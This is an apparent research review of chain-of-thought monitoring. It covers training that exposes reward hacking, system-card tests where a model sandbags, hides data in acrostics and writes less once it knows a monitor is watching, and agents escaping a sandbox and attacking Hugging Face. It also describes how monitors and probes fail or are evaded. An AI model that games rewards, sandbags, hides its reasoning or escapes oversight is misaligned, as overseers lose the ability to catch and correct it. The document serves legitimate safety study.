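Most of the improvement in the coding experiment came from replacement. Before the training, the monitor missed cheats in about 85 of every 100 attempts, and afterwards in about 17. If the model had cheated less but the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, the figure would have been 26, so less cheating explains most of the drop. When the researchers had the old, cheating model write code from the retrained model's reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% from its own reasoning. The old model could already turn honest reasoning into correct code, but it had seldom produced such reasoning itself.

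The absence of a flag is still weak evidence that a program is honest. About one in five unflagged programs counted as a cheat, meaning that it passed the visible tests but failed the full set. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, and a model that simply overlooked a case has no intent to cheat that its reasoning could reveal.

In another experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from synthetic documents to deny known defects in a fictional company's products and to keep that plan out of its reasoning. The new training cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of relevant attempts, though this result varied widely between runs. The monitor's catch rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

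In all ten examples printed in the paper, the retrained model ends its reasoning by writing out the answer it is about to give. This may be the easiest way to make reasoning predict an output. A monitor can use it to tell what the model will do, but not why. The reasoning also improved in other ways, since it connected the internal defect report to the answer, while the deceptive version had avoided addressing the report directly.

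The method also helped undamaged models. One monitor read a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and predicted whether the model would respond safely to harmful requests. The monitor's balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one benchmark. But too much of this training makes models wordy. On a set of ethical questions, the average chain of thought grew from 33 sentences to 109 within 100 training steps, so the researchers reported results from step 50.

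### Teaching a model to state what its reward favours

Yan and Hewitt tried to repair the damage that their own faulty rewards had done. They reasoned that a model discusses what its prompt contains, so a prompt that described the reward would lead the model to discuss the reward. A developer usually doesn't know that a reward is faulty, so the description has to come from the training run itself. Their method, reward description training, has four steps:

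1. Train the model as usual, and regularly save its outputs on 50 separate prompts along with the rewards they earned.
2. Give another language model the outputs for the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and ask it for eight guesses about what the reward favours.
3. Put each guess into the original model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Start the training again from the original model with that description in the prompt for half the attempts, but update the model as if the description had not been there.

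The last step teaches the model to bring up the description unprompted. Half the attempts omit the description because, in early trials that always included it, nearly every chain of thought repeated it, so the rewards could not favour the ones that did.

The description for the library's flawed test might be "high reward goes to code that returns the date the test expects". The retrained agent would then state this in its reasoning and write such code. In the actual coding task, models wrote "We need to produce buggy solution".

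The monitor's catch rate rose from 18% to 85% on average. Yan and Hewitt also report two combined scores that take false alarms into account. The score for telling whether a particular attempt cheats rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the score for telling whether a model had trained on the faulty reward rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Part of the gap between the two scores comes from the coding task, where a program that fails every test doesn't count as cheating, so a monitor that correctly reads a plan to write a buggy program loses points if the program fails every test.

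| Training | Cheating before and after | Cheats caught before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, coding | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| Mutual information, product defects | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |
| Reward descriptions, average of three tasks | 87% → 79% | 18% → 85% |

Reward descriptions work almost entirely by making cheating visible, since the models still cheated nearly as often but mostly said so. One exception was gpt-oss-120b on the length task. After the new training, it cheated in only 45% of attempts, and its monitorability did not improve.

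The method has a drawback when the reward was already sound. On the judging task, where the correct reward favoured an even split, the generated description included an instruction to aim for a tie "regardless of response quality", and the monitor flagged models that had learned to repeat it. On the coding task, one description of the correct reward wrongly stated that it favoured a particular style of program and might reject valid alternatives, when the reward depended only on passing the tests. Training on a wrong description may lead a model to state an aim that the reward did not encourage.

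A developer who reads that a reward favours buggy programs can also repair the reward instead of training a model to describe the fault. Describing it could even do harm. When the original, untrained model continued from the new coding chains of thought, it cheated 28 percentage points more often than when it continued from the old ones. The training is most useful when a developer has too many tasks to check every description, or when no one can work out what a correct reward would be.

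### What this adds up to for an overseer

Neither method makes a model reach its results for the reasons a person would. Mutual information rewards reasoning that predicts the output, whatever produced the reasoning. For example, when Haiku made up a cosine to fit a user's answer, that cosine perfectly predicted Haiku's own answer. A reward description gives a reason, but it is another model's guess about the reward.

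The limit on private codes is closer to Conjecture's ban on unaccounted computation. It penalizes new hidden meanings, but not those the original model already had, and it doesn't restrict the computation that decides what the model writes. In a test on hard science questions, the researchers looked for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. The test found at least one in 41.9% of the chains of thought before the training and 45.5% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error.

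Neither method marks where the Magic is or limits what a model can do. Either may make a model's failures easier to catch, but not more familiar to people. Someone who reviews code for a software library has seen many programmers take shortcuts, but has probably never seen one start by writing that the program needed to be buggy.

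## What happens when capable models need written reasoning less?

The externalized reasoning property described by Korbak and colleagues holds because a transformer can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write something down. Developers can raise that limit by changing the model's design, and a more capable model can do more within it, so both changes leave less written reasoning to monitor.

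### More computation between one token and the next

Suppose the library's coding agent needs 600 dependent steps to plan how to get its shortcut past a reviewer. With 50 layers, the agent needs at least 12 passes, so it has to write at least 11 tokens before it finishes the plan:

minimum tokens written = steps ÷ (layers × loops) − 1

"Loops" is the number of times each pass runs through the layers, which is 1 in an ordinary transformer. A developer can increase it with a design called recurrent depth, which sends the result of a late layer back to an early one before the model writes a token. With two loops, the minimum falls to 5 tokens, and with twelve, the agent could finish the plan without writing anything. The numbers are invented, and real models write far more than the minimum.

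Developers have a good commercial reason to use loops. In an example from the newsletter Understanding AI, a 100-layer model looped twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model but would need less memory.

Other designs reason without words. In latent chain-of-thought reasoning, the model feeds a vector (a long list of numbers) back into itself where an ordinary reasoning model would feed back a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector can carry far more, so the model loses less of what it has worked out, but a monitor has no text to read. Davies and Bearman warn that a shift to such designs would undo chain-of-thought monitoring unless some other method gave similar insight. In June 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* still treated it as an open question whether frontier models would make that shift.

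As they improve, ordinary transformers also do more reasoning without writing it out. They increasingly combine several facts in one pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested frontier models that processed filler tokens, fixed sequences unrelated to the problem, before answering. The models used the extra passes for computation, although nobody had specifically trained them to. Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but they can't lengthen a series of dependent steps, because a fixed token carries no result back to the bottom layer.

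*Think Fast* (2026) measured no-CoT capability, or how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and estimated the length of task each could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every 373 days and exceeded three minutes for the best models. The paper's median projection has it passing 25 minutes by the end of the decade.

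GPT-6 Astra may have passed that mark already. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put Astra's no-CoT horizon at 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, against 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the pace measured in *Think Fast*, a rise of that size would take

log₂(30.9 ÷ 3.6) × 373 days ≈ 1,160 days

or a little over three years. The two estimates come from different sets of tasks, so this comparison is rough. UK AISI also warned that its figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

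### What monitors could still see in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed published account of a model becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests with three kinds of monitor: one that saw only the chain of thought, one that saw only actions and outputs, and one that saw everything.

The monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length.

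It stayed open in two tests, one of which checks whether a patient's opinion sways the answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues had found the same pattern in thyroid diagnoses by much smaller models.

In coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented the same kind of workaround as an ordinary reorganization of the code into modules. OpenAI called Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with more motivated reasoning, but did not consider it proof of deliberate obfuscation.

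The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This was good news in some tests, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint that had influenced them. In another test, the monitor did better because Astra was worse at hiding. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

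OpenAI then tried to make Astra evade its monitors:

| What OpenAI asked Astra to do | Monitor that read only the chain of thought | Monitor that also saw actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
| The same, after a message mentioning the monitor | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and hide it | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
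| Do badly on software tasks, and hide it | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

In the second test, Astra wrote much less once it knew about the monitor, even though nobody had told it to hide anything. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings.

The last two rows concern sandbagging, where seeing the model's actions helped very little because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, while an attack on a server is recognizable from the actions themselves. The chain-of-thought monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's cases under the same instruction to underperform secretly on the dangerous-knowledge questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

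A test with harder reasoning also supported the case for monitoring. In each trial, OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and a secret mathematics problem that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor that saw everything always detected the mathematics. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject.

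This agrees with what Korbak and colleagues argued about long plans, but fewer plans are now long enough to require written reasoning. If the library's agent can work out in one pass how to disguise its shortcut, the test with hidden mathematics offers no reassurance, because it covers only problems that Astra has to solve in writing.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. OpenAI judged Astra more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions, and called the model's alignment the main protection against harm. It also promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but did not specify the limit. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the OpenAI summary that Zvi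 Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### From barely any control to a lot

In March 2026, OpenAI thought models were bad at changing their reasoning when told to. Its test suite for CoT controllability, CoT-Control, pairs benchmark problems with instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a particular word. OpenAI reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for then-current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures are probably compatible, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old and OpenAI's range covered only newer models.

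When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, it used the word, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. The models were much better at following such instructions in their answers than in their reasoning. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI found the models' low control over their reasoning reassuring, but said it didn't know what caused it or whether it would last.

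It did not stay low for long. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the system card gives these scores:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

UK AISI found a similar rise with its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. The levels differ because the tests are different. Longer reasoning was harder to control in both tests.

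OpenAI published examples of Astra following instructions about what to write in its reasoning. In one, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters throughout, and it did so while correctly solving a physics problem. In another, it was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer.

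OpenAI found that control and no-CoT capability had risen together, but was still investigating the cause. The second example suggests one possible reason. If a model can answer without its chain of thought, the answer doesn't depend on the text, so the model can fill the text with whatever the user asks for. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the physics example the calculation was still in the text, in alternating letters.

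The reports seem to disagree about how reinforcement learning affects models' ability to control their reasoning. In March, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning reduced this ability. In September, it wrote that Astra's control had increased over the course of reinforcement learning, "unlike previous models". In November, it reported more generally that reinforcement learning can increase control.

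The March finding came largely from OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose score fell by more than a factor of ten when researchers trained it on mathematics. Astra is far more capable and had a different training programme, so both results can be true. Reinforcement learning has no fixed effect on control, and its effect may depend on what the tasks reward, how strong the model was beforehand and how long its reasoning becomes. Longer reasoning cannot explain all of Astra's rise, because OpenAI compared its models at equal lengths. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the other causes.

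We can no longer infer, as people could have in March, that more reinforcement learning will keep chains of thought hard to manipulate.

### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models affect monitorability, using no-CoT capability and controllability as proxies.

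Pretraining mattered because models that predicted text better (those with lower perplexity) reasoned better without a chain of thought (CoT). Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models "will become harder to monitor through their CoT" as developers build more intelligent ones.

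The perplexity result is the hardest to address because every developer wants a better base model, and making one apparently reduces the model's need to write out its reasoning. By contrast, a developer can choose not to loop layers or keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

OpenAI calls both no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies. No-CoT capability measures what a model can do when it can't reason in writing. If the library's agent could repair the calendar without written reasoning but normally writes its reasoning anyway, a monitor can still read it. Controllability measures how well a model can follow a user's instructions about its reasoning, but an agent that can write its reasoning in alternating capitals might never try to deceive anyone. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading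 monitors.

Astra scored much higher than Sol on both proxies, and it was also harder to monitor in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything. This suggests that the proxies are still related to monitorability. But the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how close that relationship is.

### The dispute over architecture

OpenAI's critics doubted that better capabilities alone explained Astra's decline. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he too was worried about monitorability. A few days later he published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay that discusses why monitorability is necessary and hard to keep.

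A factor of two is small compared with the twelve loops in the library example. But Pachocki was comparing Astra with GPT-4, a 2023 model, so we can't tell from his comparison how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Depth is also a poor guide to what a model can do without written reasoning. UK AISI's estimate of Astra's no-CoT horizon was more than eight times Sol's, and a better-trained network may use each layer more effectively.

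In the system card, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that its architecture did not cause Astra's gains in control. *Astra is hard to monitor* incorrectly says that this denial also covered no-CoT ability. The card's narrower claim is consistent with the November study, which found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. The critic accepted that capability gains explain much of the decline, but suggested another possible cause, which is that pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of laboratories monitoring chains of thought.

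Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety department: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni are joint first authors on the 2025 position paper, which they and their colleagues wrote when neither worked at OpenAI. Understanding AI collected both sides' accounts.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the only reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, she had asked the company to remove that access, and she reported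 the mistake within minutes.

Korbak believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve it. They argued in an open letter that companies that rely on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. They also denied tipping off The Information, which had reported in September on the new model's ability to hide its thinking.

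OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a later statement, its research leaders called this a significant breach of trust. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company encourages internal discussion of such concerns.

No public evidence settles why OpenAI dismissed them. Understanding AI points out that a company would have reason to deny retaliating whether or not it had done so. The technical disagreement is easier to judge. OpenAI's November study, which lists Korbak as an author for work he did before he left, supports the three researchers' warning that monitorability is declining. It does not show how much of Astra's decline came from recurrent depth.

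Outsiders need details of a model's architecture to check how much reasoning it can do without writing it out. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* recommends that companies publish externally verified information about how much of this latent reasoning their designs allow. It suggests using Google DeepMind's measure of opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest series of dependent steps a model can take without going through readable text. A company could publish this number without revealing much else about its design.

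Davies and Bearman acknowledge that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, and describe some partial arrangements for sharing information. In a pilot assessment, companies gave METR raw chains of thought from internal models under agreed terms. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural details with evaluators when those details are highly relevant to risk, but it considers leaks of such information a serious danger.

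In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) make a legal case for keeping AI systems open to scrutiny. They argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, so developers must not make systems harder to scrutinize in exchange for new capabilities. They start from the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

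If the library's agent deletes the loan records, a court may want to know whether the agent misread an instruction, whether somebody told it to delete them, and whether its developer could have foreseen the danger. The server's log would show the same deletion in each case. A record of the agent's reasoning could help distinguish these cases, but only to the extent that it is faithful, and the answer might still depend more on what the people involved knew.

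### What developers add to the text

OpenAI no longer relies on chains of thought alone to monitor its models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system. Activation probes first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Other agents can investigate a full transcript and alert a person. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

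OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This somewhat supports the company's earlier claim that monitoring would probably have caught them, though OpenAI ran the test itself. The recorded agents also could not react to the new monitors, and Astra wrote less as soon as it knew a monitor was reading.

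In a live case in September, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Seeing the chain of thought does not always help a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a UK AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The explanations may have persuaded it, as a reviewer at the library might accept a shortcut that the agent described as tidying up the code. But OpenAI did not say how many records the test covered or why the monitor did worse.

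UK AISI also said that models from the same family might share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Unlike monitors that read a reasoning trace, probes don't depend on what a model writes. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared the two methods using planted hints. In mathematics, reliance on the hint often left a mismatch in the trace, and a monitor that read the trace could do as well as the probe.

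A latent model doesn't write out its reasoning, so the researchers used a "verbalizer" to turn its internal states into text. Monitors trained on that text matched the probe in mathematics but not in question answering. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, monitoring still mostly worked for mathematics but got worse for question answering. A developer who moved to latent reasoning could therefore recover some of the lost ability to monitor it, but would have to test each kind of task separately.

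Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert oversight would be detectable. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study models' internals during training. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but thought it fell short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

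### Is reading the internals a return to Conjecture's goal?

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argued that the monitorability of written reasoning would not last anyway, and that latent models would be easier to interpret because they compress a whole thought into one internal state. At the time, the best public latent models were about the size of GPT-2. The results with verbalizers give limited support to the claim that latent models are easier to interpret, since text recovered from latent states was useful in mathematics but less so in question answering.

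If interpretability worked well enough, it could provide much of what Conjecture wanted. Engineers could trace how the library's agent arrived at a line of code, including any reasoning it never wrote down, and detect whether the test's expected answer had influenced the program without the agent writing that down. The method of Lindsey and colleagues can do this only partially, and only for some prompts. Understanding AI concludes that such work has so far yielded few practical techniques for supervising models.

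A probe does much less than that, because it detects only what engineers have trained it to look for. If the library trained a probe to recognise when its agent is copying an expected answer, the probe would not show how the agent found the faulty file, and it might miss other kinds of shortcut.

It could still be worth having. In the earlier example where the monitor caught only 10 of 100 cheats among 1,000 passing changes, an unflagged change had a 9.2% chance of being a cheat. Now suppose the probe catches 70% of the cheats, wrongly flags 2% of the honest changes, and fails independently of the monitor:

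cheats left = 90 × 0.30 = 27

honest changes left = 891 × 0.98 ≈ 873

chance that an unflagged change is a cheat = 27 ÷ (27 + 873) = 3%

The library would be about three times safer without understanding its agent any better. But as with a monitor that reads text, a probe's catch rate on planted cases can be higher than its real catch rate, and training or selecting against the probe carries the same risks.

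Interpretability researchers try to work out what an already trained network does, whereas Conjecture wanted the Magic marked in advance. Probes require even less of a system. OpenAI has said that monitorability need not come from chains of thought, and could come from activations, "confessions" (in which a model reports its own misconduct), or a mixture. Any of these would serve its purpose if it caught misbehaviour, even if nobody could explain how the model reached its results.
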